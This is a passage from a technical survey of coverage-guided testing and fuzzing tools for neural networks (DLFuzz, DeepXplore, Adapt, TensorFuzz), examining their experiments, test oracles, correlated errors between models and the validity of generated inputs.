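- Strategy 1 selects neurons that earlier tests have covered often.
- Strategy 2 selects neurons that earlier tests have covered rarely.
- Strategy 3 selects neurons with the largest weights, on the assumption that they have more influence on other neurons.
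- Strategy 4 selects neurons whose activation is close to the threshold, since a small change can switch them on or off.

Strategies 1 and 2 are based on experience with ordinary software, where code that runs very often or very rarely seems more likely to contain defects. It is unclear whether this holds for neurons. Strategy 1 is also an odd way to raise coverage, because the neurons it selects are already covered and increasing their activation adds no coverage by itself. Guo and colleagues hope that unusually strong activations will activate other neurons in later layers.

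All four strategies reached higher coverage than DeepXplore on the two networks tested, and the differences among the four were small. Strategy 1 seemed slightly better and became the default. Guo, Song and colleagues (2020) also report in the journal version, *Coverage Guided Differential Adversarial Testing of Deep Learning Systems*, that every strategy outperformed DeepXplore.

### Results on six networks

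The main experiment used the six MNIST and ImageNet networks from the DeepXplore paper. For each network, Guo and colleagues picked 20 images at random as seeds and ran both DLFuzz and DeepXplore on a computer with one graphics card.

On VGG-16, DLFuzz produced 89 adversarial inputs and DeepXplore 13, an increase of 585% and the largest of the six. The smallest increase was 135%, on one of the digit networks, where DLFuzz produced 47 and DeepXplore 20. The average increase was 339%. DeepXplore moves on after the first disagreement for each seed, so it could produce at most 20, whereas DLFuzz can record many inputs from one seed.

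The table gives the average distance of the inputs from their originals and the average time to generate one input.

| Network | Neurons | Distance, DeepXplore → DLFuzz | Seconds per input, DeepXplore → DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 52 | 8.26 → 0.27–0.28 | 0.71 → 0.56 |
| LeNet-4 | 148 | 8.26 → 0.27–0.28 | 0.71 → 0.63 |
| LeNet-5 | 268 | 8.26 → 0.27–0.28 | 0.71 → 0.59 |
| VGG-16 | 14,888 | 0.082 → 0.017 | 10.5 → 3.5 |
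| VGG-19 | 16,168 | 0.082 → 0.015 | 10.5 → 3.7 |
| ResNet50 | 94,056 | 0.082 → 0.010 | 10.5 → 16.7 |

DeepXplore has the same figures for all three networks in a group because it tests them together.

DLFuzz's changes were 80% to 97% smaller than DeepXplore's. The distances in the table are comparable only within one dataset, because the MNIST and ImageNet figures seem to use different scales. On MNIST, 8.26 fits a plain L2 distance, because shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives about the same distance. On ImageNet, a change with a plain L2 distance of 0.082 would be invisible, yet Guo and colleagues describe DeepXplore's changes as visible, so these figures are probably fractions of the image's L2 norm.

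A typical MNIST digit, as a vector of pixel values, has a length of about 9, so a distance of 0.27 is roughly 3% of it. The average adversarial input on MNIST therefore exceeds the 0.02 limit in both absolute and relative distance. This is possible only because the limit does not apply to the images that DLFuzz reports. The changes are still not visible, since 0.27 spread evenly over 784 pixels is about 0.01 per pixel.

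The small changes are what one would expect from the two designs, since only DLFuzz depends on staying close to the original.

DLFuzz was faster than DeepXplore on five of the six networks, taking about a third of the time on VGG-16 and VGG-19. On ResNet50 it took 16.7 seconds per input, 59% longer than DeepXplore. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the time needed to select neurons in such a large network. The paper's headline time saving of 20.11% is the average of the six percentages, including the loss on ResNet50, so it describes none of the large networks well.

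The gain in neuron coverage was small. It ranged from 1.10% to 5.59% across the networks and averaged 2.86%, although the best combination of settings gained 13.42%. If these are percentage points, the average gain on a network the size of LeNet-1 is one or two neurons.

### Inspection of 366 images

To check whether mutation had changed what the images showed, Guo and colleagues looked at all 366 adversarial inputs that DLFuzz generated. They found no case where it had, and they describe the mutated images as nearly the same as the originals.

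This is good evidence that the changes were small enough on these images, with some qualifications. The inspectors were the tool's own developers. The 366 images came from at most 120 originals (20 seeds for each of six networks), and they aren't independent cases because changes to copies of the same original tend to be either all small enough or all too large. MNIST and ImageNet mostly contain clear pictures of one thing, so the result may not carry over to data with many borderline images.

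When a picture looks unchanged but its label changes, Guo and colleagues conclude that at least one of the two labels is wrong, and it may be the first. This rarely matters on MNIST, because the networks label nearly every test digit correctly. It can matter a good deal on ImageNet, where Lee and colleagues list accuracies of 71.3% for VGG-19 and 76.4% for ResNet-50, so about five of 20 randomly drawn photographs would start with a wrong label. When the label of such a photograph flips, the new label may be the right one. The flip still exposes a fault, but the image that shows it may be the original rather than the saved one. Lee and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their own experiments by starting only from images that the networks labelled correctly.

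### Retraining on the adversarial inputs

Guo and colleagues also added 114 adversarial images to the training set of the three MNIST networks and retrained them. Accuracy rose by up to 1.8% within five epochs.

The 1.8% figure is hard to interpret. Pei and colleagues reported accuracies of 98.33% to 98.96% for the same three networks on the MNIST test images, so even a perfect score would be a gain of at most 1.67 percentage points. The 1.8% therefore cannot be a gain on those images from those starting accuracies, and Guo and colleagues do not say which images they used to measure it.

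The cause of the gain is also uncertain. Five more epochs of training might improve a network even without new images, and Guo and colleagues report no run that separates the two effects. The DeepXplore experiment compared its images with the same number of random and adversarial ones, which made it more informative. The 114 new images are also very few compared with the 60,000 already in the training set. Guo and colleagues expect larger gains from more adversarial inputs but did not test this.

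### Many adversarial inputs from few seeds

A loop that reuses its own outputs is especially likely to produce a high count made up mostly of near-copies, a problem Pei and colleagues noted.

Lee and colleagues measured this when they compared neuron-selection strategies on four networks. They gave each seed ten minutes on the digit networks and an hour on the ImageNet ones. They counted the adversarial inputs, the seeds that yielded at least one, and the distinct wrong labels. If a network mislabels two copies of one image as "4" and a third as "7", that counts as two wrong labels.

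They tested DLFuzz in two forms. One always selected the most frequently activated neurons, the strategy that had done best in the original paper. The other rotated among three of the four strategies. A baseline selected neurons at random. Each cell below gives, in order, the average number of adversarial inputs per seed, the total number of distinct wrong labels, and the number of seeds that yielded at least one adversarial input.

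| Network | Best single strategy | Three strategies in turn | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 542; 3; 3 of 20 | 424; 33; 16 of 20 | 192; 38; 17 of 20 |
| LeNet-5 | 2; 4; 4 of 20 | 184; 45; 18 of 20 | 225; 39; 17 of 20 |
| VGG-19 | 4,713; 9; 8 of 10 | 2,131; 100; 9 of 10 | 1,135; 56; 6 of 10 |
| ResNet-50 | 598; 8; 5 of 10 | 1,095; 11; 6 of 10 | 713; 10; 5 of 10 |

On VGG-19, the best single strategy produced about 47,000 adversarial inputs from ten photographs, but the network gave them only nine distinct wrong labels. Random selection produced a quarter as many inputs, with 56 distinct wrong labels. On LeNet-4, the single strategy produced nearly three times as many inputs as random selection, but all of them came from three seeds.

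Lee and colleagues explain that the most frequently activated neurons stay the same as testing proceeds, so the search keeps pushing in the same direction and generates many similar images. Strategy 1 also reinforces itself, because increasing a neuron's activation makes it active more often, which keeps it among the most frequently activated neurons.

Taking turns among the strategies removed most of the problem. It found more distinct wrong labels than random selection on three of the four networks, though only one more on ResNet-50. Random selection did better on LeNet-4. The elaborate strategies therefore have only a modest and uneven advantage over choosing neurons at random.

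Unlike the original DLFuzz, the loop that Lee and colleagues describe takes its gradient only from the chosen neurons and omits the terms for the original and rival classes. The experiment therefore compares ways of choosing neurons and does not measure how well the full objective finds failures. With the class terms restored, each step would also push directly towards a new label, and the choice of neurons might matter less. Lee and colleagues also kept the average distance within 0.05, whereas DLFuzz uses 0.02 for its seeds.

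The original experiment's counts have the same weakness, however. Guo and colleagues report 89 adversarial inputs on VGG-16, but not how many of the 20 seeds produced them or how many different wrong labels the network gave them.

### Learning which neurons to choose

Lee and colleagues' own tool, Adapt, replaces the fixed strategies with one that changes during the test. It describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether the neuron lies in the last quarter of the layers, whether its weights are among the largest 10%, and whether any test has activated it yet. A strategy is a list of 29 numbers, one for each feature. A neuron's score is the sum of the numbers for the features it has, and Adapt tries to increase the activation of the ten highest-scoring neurons.

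Adapt starts with random strategies and records which neurons each one covers. It then keeps a group that together covered the most neurons, mixes the numbers from pairs of them, adds a little random noise and tries the resulting strategies.

On VGG-19, Adapt reached 67.8% neuron coverage and found 265 distinct wrong labels. The next-best method, DLFuzz using three strategies in turn, reached 49.5% and found 100. On LeNet-5, Adapt found 109 wrong labels out of a possible 180, since each of the 20 digit images has nine wrong labels.

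The numbers that Adapt learned also provide evidence about DLFuzz's strategies. On both LeNet networks, a high activation count became one of the worst reasons to select a neuron, which contradicts strategy 1. On ResNet-50, having some of the largest weights became one of the best reasons, which supports strategy 3. The learned preferences differed enough between networks that no single fixed rule is likely to suit all of them.

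## Which failures each kind of oracle can detect

DLFuzz compares a network's predictions before and after mutating an image, while DeepXplore compares the predictions of different networks on the same image. Neither tool checks predictions against the correct label, so both miss some failures and raise some false alarms, though on different inputs.

### Five cases

Suppose a tester is examining network A, has a second network B for the same task, and mutates a picture of a 9. The cross-referencing oracle compares A's and B's predictions on the mutated picture. The invariance check uses only A and compares its predictions on the original and mutated pictures.

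| Case | Cross-referencing oracle | Invariance check |
|---|---|---|
| A is right on the seed and wrong after the mutation | Flags it if B answers differently; the flag is correct | Flags it; the flag is correct |
| A gives the same wrong answer on both pictures | Flags it if B answers differently; the flag is correct | No flag; it misses the failure |
| A and B give the same wrong answer on the mutated picture | No flag; it misses the failure | Flags it if A was right on the seed; the flag is correct |
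| A is wrong on the seed and right after the mutation | Flags it only if B answers differently; the flag is correct, but the error is B's | Flags it; A does have a fault, but the saved picture is the one A got right |
| The mutation changes the true class | Flags it if A and B disagree; the flag is correct if the picture still has one clear class | False alarm if A follows the change; missed failure if A keeps its old answer |

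The second row shows the largest gap in the invariance check. VGG-19 mislabels about 29 of every 100 ImageNet photographs, and the check records a pass whenever a small mutation doesn't change the wrong label. If the mutation changes the label to another wrong class, the check correctly flags the photograph. Comparing A with B can expose a mislabeled photograph without any mutation. But DeepXplore's search starts from seeds on which the networks agree, so the tester has to collect disagreements on unmodified seeds separately.

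If a mutation fools every network in the same way, DeepXplore reports nothing, whereas DLFuzz detects the failure because A's answer has changed. If both networks were already wrong about the seed and neither changes its answer, both oracles miss the error. DeepXplore may still find it if the search happens to push one network to the right answer. With three networks, the majority vote would then give the picture the wrong label, because the two that kept their answer are wrong.

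In the fourth row, if the tester labels the saved picture with A's answer on the seed, retraining reinforces the network's mistake.

In the last row, the cross-referencing oracle still works if the mutation has turned the 9 into a clear 4, because when A outputs 4 and B outputs 9, one of them must be wrong. But if the figure is halfway between the two digits, a disagreement may show only that the picture is ambiguous.

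### How much of DLFuzz's lead is real

Guo and colleagues reported that DLFuzz produced more adversarial inputs than DeepXplore, with smaller changes and in less time per input on average. Much of this advantage comes from differences in what the two tools count as adversarial and which changes they permit.

DeepXplore can report at most one difference per seed, and on the digit networks it found differences for all 20 seeds. DLFuzz found 47 inputs on one of those networks, which is consistent with both tools having succeeded on every seed. On VGG-16, DeepXplore found 13 differences, so it failed on seven seeds. Even if DLFuzz succeeded on all 20, it succeeded on only 54% more seeds than DeepXplore, although the raw counts show a 585% advantage.

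The time per input has a similar flaw. Pei and colleagues observed that finding the first difference for a seed tends to be much harder than finding further ones. DeepXplore's average includes only first differences, while DLFuzz's also includes the easier later ones. However, DeepXplore's 20 differences are spread over three networks, because the search randomly chooses which network's answer to try to change. A tester who cares about only one network therefore gets about seven relevant tests.

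The comparison of distances depends on which of DeepXplore's constraints was used. Guo and colleagues do not specify it in the paper or in the instructions for their code. The lighting constraint is the most likely, because Pei and colleagues used it for all their image experiments except a gallery of examples, and the reported distance of 8.26 on MNIST fits a uniform shift in brightness. Such a shift produces a large distance because it changes every pixel. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of √784 × 0.1 = 2.8, ten times DLFuzz's average, and leaves the digit legible.

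DLFuzz still has the advantage of needing only one network. A team with a single proprietary model can run it without training a second network or obtaining a competitor's weights, and can detect failures that a second network would share. The value of detecting these shared failures depends on how often they occur in separately built networks.

### Programs written separately

Pei and colleagues assume that independently built networks rarely make the same mistake, as software engineers had earlier assumed about ordinary programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a form of this, with two programs controlling its slats and flaps. Some advocates also proposed testing two versions against each other on many inputs and treating an output as correct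 whenever they agreed, which is the reasoning behind a cross-referencing oracle.

In 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested the premise directly. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested 28th program.

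Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 127 such inputs if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program also failed on all 323.

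Different people naturally made some of the same mistakes. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of all faults involved two or more programs.

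These figures overstate what a comparison would miss. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same input with different outputs, which a comparison would detect. The experiment also covers only one small problem. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But the result does show that developing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent, and Pei and colleagues' argument assumes that it is.

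### How often models share mistakes

How many errors a second model can expose depends on its accuracy and on the correlation between the two models' errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. (Jana is also one of DeepXplore's authors.) If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

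P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the overlap due to correlated errors, which is zero when ρ = 0.

If two networks each get 1% of images wrong and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.01% of images, so the second network is right on 99% of the images that the first gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.28, an average from one of Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, both are wrong on 0.29% of images, and the second network is right on only 71% of the images that the first gets wrong. For accurate networks, then, even a modest correlation accounts for nearly all the shared failures.

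Gorbett and colleagues measured the errors that 15 language models shared when judging whether short claims were true. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read each model's verdict from its activations. On average, comparing two models exposed only 39% to 43% of the more accurate model's errors, depending on the kind of probe.

Choosing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, helped very little. With one kind of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With the other kind, the shared acceptance rate was slightly higher across families than within them. These models had error rates much higher than 1%, so about half of their shared errors were chance overlap, which choosing different families can't remove.

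When a question has only two answers, two models that are both wrong must agree. An image classifier has more classes, so two networks can give different wrong answers, in which case comparing them reveals that at least one is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models answering questions with up to ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

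Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same errors more often. But so did accurate models from different companies with different architectures. If this pattern holds for other kinds of network, a second network becomes a weaker check on the first as both become more accurate.

Shared errors also undermine majority-vote labels, which DeepXplore uses for retraining. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test of 15 models in which those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting could not identify which one.

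*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Surprising outcomes account for part of any such correlation, since they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

All these measurements concern language models on ordinary questions, so the percentages may not carry over to image classifiers and mutated images. DeepXplore's results can't show how often image classifiers make the same mistake, because its objective steers the search towards images on which the other networks keep their original answer. A tester with two networks could estimate this by running DLFuzz on one and giving the resulting images to the other. Comparing the two networks' answers would miss the failures on images that both mislabel in the same way.

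### When a small change alters the right answer

The invariance check instead assumes that a small mutation leaves the true class unchanged. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as common among tools that generate test images. Guo and colleagues inspected their own 366 images and found none whose true class had changed.

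Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had outsiders check the assumption. They ran five tools on three datasets, including SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house numbers. They also modified DeepXplore to look for errors in a single network, which made it more comparable to DLFuzz. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each of the two digit datasets, using seeds that showed a 5, and 20 for ImageNet, using seeds that showed a pizza.

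The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or said it showed nothing of the right kind. The table leaves out images on which the two disagreed. Its last column gives the share of the recognisable images that still showed the seed's class.

| Dataset | Tool | Recognisable | Still the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
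| MNIST | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% |

The results for DLFuzz on MNIST and ImageNet largely confirm the inspection by Guo and colleagues, although the ImageNet figure is based on 20 pictures of pizza. On SVHN, people no longer saw a 5 in half of the recognisable images, so the network's change of answer on those images is not by itself evidence of an error.

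DeepXplore's images kept their class more often on SVHN, even though its changes are usually larger, so a small change doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its class. One possible reason is that a tiny change is most likely to flip the label of a picture that already resembles another digit. People may also have misread some of the blurry originals, but the comparison includes no unmodified photographs to show how often this happens.

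The study also casts doubt on the model that Dola and colleagues trained to recognise invalid images in place of human judges. It accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's MNIST images, although people recognised all of them. MNIST digits have a completely black background, and DLFuzz's noise often brightens it slightly, which is enough for the model to reject a legible digit. People would therefore probably reject fewer than the 42% of tests that Dola and colleagues classed as invalid. The model can also accept images that people don't recognise. On ImageNet, it accepted every image from a tool called Sinvad, but people recognised only 60% of the ones they agreed on.

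Sinvad is one of the newer tools that create images with a generative model instead of adding noise to pixels. These images can look natural but show something other than what was intended. On SVHN, people recognised 90% of Sinvad's images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reduced this problem by restricting how far the generator could move from typical images. Two human judges accepted 11 of 25 MNIST test cases (44%) without the restriction and 80% with a moderate restriction. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also uses human judges and separately counts images where they are unsure whether the original class remains. A tester can have people judge a random sample of flagged images in the same way to estimate how many of the remaining flags are false alarms.

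### Language models and reworded questions

Testers can't limit changes to text by pixel distance, so they usually reword a sentence and require the network to give the same answer. This assumes that the rewording preserves the meaning. When the output is also text, testers need a rule for deciding whether two differently worded answers agree.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a large experiment of this kind, which *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) summarises. The researchers collected 191 relations from earlier work, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since superseded. On average, 18% of the tests failed, and the failure rate for individual relations was as high as 80%.

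Many of these failures were false alarms. One relation replaces keywords with unrelated terms, but software cannot always identify either correctly. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from the similarity score used to compare the two answers.

Repeating the tests did not separate true failures from false alarms. The researchers reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 62% of them failed in at least six of the ten runs, so most of the failures were not random variation. But 21% of the true failures and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. A false alarm can recur because the model gets the same badly reworded question in every run.

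Logical opposites give a more reliable relation. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If a model accepts both, the tester knows it has made an error without needing to know which claim is false. This also detects errors that two models share, which comparing their answers would miss.

In the worked example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, and this contradiction reveals the error. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the models do not both contradict themselves. In the experiments, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, after a correction for their tendency to answer yes.

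Checking a model for contradictions finds fewer errors when the model is consistent. Gorbett and colleagues note that a model trained to answer opposite claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, even when it is wrong. Retraining an image classifier on DLFuzz's output carries the same risk. If the network learns to give a picture and its mutated copy the same label, it will pass more invariance checks, including those where it mislabels both pictures.

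## TensorFuzz: random mutation and distance between activations

Odena and Goodfellow (2018) present TensorFuzz as a coverage-guided fuzzer for any network written in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. It mutates inputs at random, as AFL does, without computing gradients. The tester defines what counts as an error, whereas DeepXplore has a built-in check for disagreement between networks and DLFuzz has one for a changed label.

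Random mutation changes a network's scores much less than following the gradient does. In the earlier example of a 10,000-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of the gradient raised a class score by about 1. If the direction at each pixel is random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, a hundred times less. A random fuzzer therefore needs many steps and a way to tell which of them produced new behavior in the network.

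### The four parts

The tester starts TensorFuzz with at least one valid input, such as an image of the right size or text that uses only characters from the training data. Four components then run in turn.

The input chooser picks the next seed to mutate. Picking uniformly at random worked acceptably, but Odena and Goodfellow found it faster to favour recent additions. If seed c_k joined the list at time t_k, the probability of choosing it at time t is

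p(c_k, t) = e^(t_k − t) / Σⱼ e^(t_j − t).

Suppose three seeds joined at times 1, 2 and 3. At time 3 their numerators are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which gives them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%.

Odena and Goodfellow reason that a recent input is more likely to lead to new coverage, and that this advantage fades with time. The formula does not quite capture the fading, because the factor e^(−t) appears in every term and cancels. The probabilities therefore stay the same until another seed arrives, even if the newest one has produced nothing for a long time. They also depend on the unit of time. If the three seeds had joined ten units apart, the newest would have a probability of 99.995%, and the fuzzer would leave most of its original seeds unused.

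The mutator changes the chosen seed. For images, it adds white noise, an independent random amount at each pixel, at a level the tester sets. The tester can also cap the L-infinity distance between each mutated image and the original image it descends from, so even a long chain of mutations cannot exceed the cap. For text, the mutator deletes, inserts or replaces one character at a random position.

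The objective function receives the outputs the tester has requested and flags the input if they meet the tester's error condition. That condition could be DLFuzz's invariance check or a rule about a single output. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025) describes a fuzzer that uses a single-output rule to test networks that turn camera images into patterns of nerve stimulation. It mutates the images at random and records any stimulation that breaks stated safety limits.

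The coverage analyser determines whether the mutated input becomes a seed, regardless of whether the input fails the objective function's test.

### When an activation vector counts as new

Odena and Goodfellow wanted a coverage measure that takes little compute, works for any architecture and is hard to exhaust. They rejected neuron coverage partly because other researchers had needed only 25 randomly chosen test images to reach nearly 100% neuron coverage on an MNIST classifier.

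Their measure treats the activations of a chosen layer as one vector. TensorFuzz keeps the vector of every seed. When a mutated input produces a vector v, the analyser finds the nearest stored vector and adds the input to the seed list if

min_k ‖v − v_k‖ > L,

where ‖v − v_k‖ is the straight-line distance and the tester sets L. Recording only the class scores, or only the layer before them, often worked well.

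Comparing v with every stored vector becomes slow as the list grows, so TensorFuzz uses an approximate search that examines only some of them. The search can miss the nearest neighbour and overestimate the distance, so the fuzzer sometimes keeps an input that is not really new.

The two-neuron network from the DLFuzz example illustrates the rule. Its neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 0.3). The table shows the rule applied to four mutated images in order, with L = 0.2.

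| Image (x₁, x₂) | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Nearest stored vector | Distance | Becomes a seed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (0.50, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.20) | none | none | already a seed |
| 1: (0.47, 0.43) | (0.51, 0.26) | seed | 0.11 | no |
| 2: (0.40, 0.45) | (0.35, 0.35) | seed | 0.29 | yes |
| 3: (0.42, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.30) | image 2 | 0.09 | no |
| 4: (0.30, 0.50) | (0.10, 0.50) | image 2 | 0.29 | yes |

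Image 1 changed the network's answer from A to B. If the tester's objective function checks for a changed label, TensorFuzz reports image 1 but does not mutate it further. Image 3 is far enough from the original seed, at a distance of 0.21, but too close to image 2, which is already in the corpus.

With a threshold of 0.5, neuron coverage would reject all four images because none of them activates h₂ strongly enough. The distance rule keeps images 2 and 4 as intermediate steps, and a further mutation in the same direction would cover h₂. AFL builds a valid file piece by piece in the same way.

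### Setting L

With L = 0.05, all four images in the table would become seeds. When nearly every mutation counts as new, coverage no longer guides the search, so the fuzzer moves at random from one recent image to the next while the list of stored vectors keeps growing. With L = 0.6, none of the four would become a seed, since even image 4 is only 0.58 from the original. The fuzzer would then keep mutating the starting image, which is random search.

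The useful range between these extremes can be narrow. If the vector has ten class scores, halving L can multiply the number of vectors that fit in the same region by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

When Demir, Eniser and Sen (2019) compared TensorFuzz with their own tool, *DeepSmartFuzzer*, they found the original threshold so small for their networks that "every little mutation could increase the coverage". They raised it to 30² for LeNet-1, 13² for LeNet-4, 11² for LeNet-5 and 3² for a classifier of small colour photographs. These are presumably squared distances, so the distances themselves vary tenfold, and a value of L that suits one network may be useless for another.

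With these larger thresholds, TensorFuzz added an average of only 0.33 new vectors in two hours on LeNet-1, 1.33 on LeNet-5 and none on the other two networks. DeepSmartFuzzer, which changes brightness, contrast and blur in parts of an image and learns which changes increase coverage, added between 42 and 205. Demir and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves, and a value between theirs and the original might have worked better for TensorFuzz. But the result fits the arithmetic above, since white noise seldom moves the activations far in one step.

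### Numerical errors

The first experiment looked for NaN ("not a number"), a special value that marks an undefined result. This fault has nothing to do with labels. Computers store numbers with limited range and precision, so a number that is too large becomes infinity and one too close to zero becomes zero (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018, *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*). Further arithmetic on these values can produce NaN. For example, the usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, takes the logarithm of class probabilities. If a probability rounds to zero, its logarithm is −∞, and multiplying that by zero gives NaN.

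NaN is never a correct score, so checking for it is like checking whether an ordinary program crashes. The check needs no label or second network, and it remains valid no matter how much the image has changed.

Odena and Goodfellow deliberately gave an MNIST classifier a badly written cross-entropy loss. They trained it for 35,000 steps, until it labelled 98% of the validation images correctly, and confirmed that no image in MNIST caused a numerical error. TensorFuzz then found an input that caused one in each of ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

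The distance rule probably helps here because it favours images whose activations differ from all earlier ones, and extreme values cause these errors. But the experiment does not isolate that effect, because the random search probably mutated only the original images and so could not accumulate noise over many mutations as TensorFuzz can. A fairer baseline would keep some mutated images at random and mutate those further.

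Odena and Goodfellow also defend not using gradients. Gradient ascent needs a quantity that increases as the search gets closer to its goal, and there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN. This argument is convincing when the tester doesn't know which operation is unsafe, but a tester who suspects a particular logarithm could use gradients to push its input towards zero. The argument also doesn't apply to wrong labels, because class scores measure how close the network is to changing its answer.

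The fault in this experiment was planted, but the tool later found real ones. In the conference version of *TensorFuzz*, Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2019) report finding broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories. They combined the fuzzer with property-based testing, in which a tester states a property that a function should always have and the system generates inputs that might violate it.

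### Unwanted text from a language model

Odena and Goodfellow also tested a small language model that produces text one character at a time. They trained it on a collection of Shakespeare's writing and gave it a short opening string to continue. They counted it as an error if the model repeated the same word too many times in a row or output one of ten banned words. For coverage, they used the model's internal state after it had read the opening string.

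TensorFuzz and random search each ran for 24 hours. Both produced repeated words. TensorFuzz produced six of the ten banned words, and random search produced one.

Odena and Goodfellow ran each method only once here, so this is weaker evidence than the ten runs in the first experiment. They also reset the random number generator to the same state before every sample, and the model uses this generator to pick characters according to their probabilities. The reset makes each failure repeatable, but a banned word may appear because of that particular sequence of random numbers rather than because the opening string makes it likely. Rerunning each flagged string with many different random seeds would distinguish these two explanations.

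### A network and its 16-bit copy

The remaining experiment compared a network with a quantised copy, which stores its numbers in fewer bits. Developers quantise networks to make them smaller and faster, particularly on phones, and want to know whether this changes the networks' answers.

Odena and Goodfellow trained an MNIST classifier with 32-bit numbers, then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The objective function flagged any image on which they disagreed, and the coverage analyser used only the 32-bit network's activations. TensorFuzz found disagreements for about 70% of the starting images, while random search with the same number of mutations found none. The plot shows ten of these runs, and if the 70% means seven out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

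The mutated images stayed within an L-infinity distance of 0.4 from their originals, because disagreement between the two networks matters less on a meaningless image. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise of that size would be plainly visible, but comparing two networks, unlike checking invariance, does not require the image to keep its class.

This is a cross-referencing oracle, as in DeepXplore, but the tester creates the second network by rounding the first, so there is no need to find or train an independent one. The comparison therefore detects only errors that the rounding introduces.

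Rounding to 16 bits changes each stored number by at most about 0.1%. Class scores of 8.00 and 7.99 may swap places as a result, but scores of 8.00 and 5.00 almost certainly will not. The fuzzer therefore has to bring an image very close to the boundary between two classes.

TensorFuzz's coverage rule does not reward images that bring the two networks closer to disagreeing. Later tools search for disagreement more directly. DiffChaser (2019) favours images on which either network is nearly undecided. Tian and colleagues found that DiffChaser needed an average of 3,643 queries to find a disagreement, compared with 25 for their own tool, DFLARE. They also found that DiffChaser's success rate fell to around 20% on ImageNet. *DiverGet* (2022) also reports finding more disagreements than DiffChaser, in tests on remote-sensing images.

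The approach has since spread to language models. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs on which a model's safety behaviour changes with numerical precision. They succeeded in 84.0% of cases on average when comparing two 16-bit formats, and in 99.5% when comparing 16-bit and 8-bit integers.

### Disagreements on ordinary images

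Such disagreements can sometimes be found without fuzzing. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers with widely used software and compared their answers on 7,854 unmodified photographs. Conversions that kept full 32-bit arithmetic changed no answers, and 16-bit versions changed at most 0.33%. The 8-bit versions that kept their accuracy within one percentage point still changed 2.42% to 4.07% of answers.

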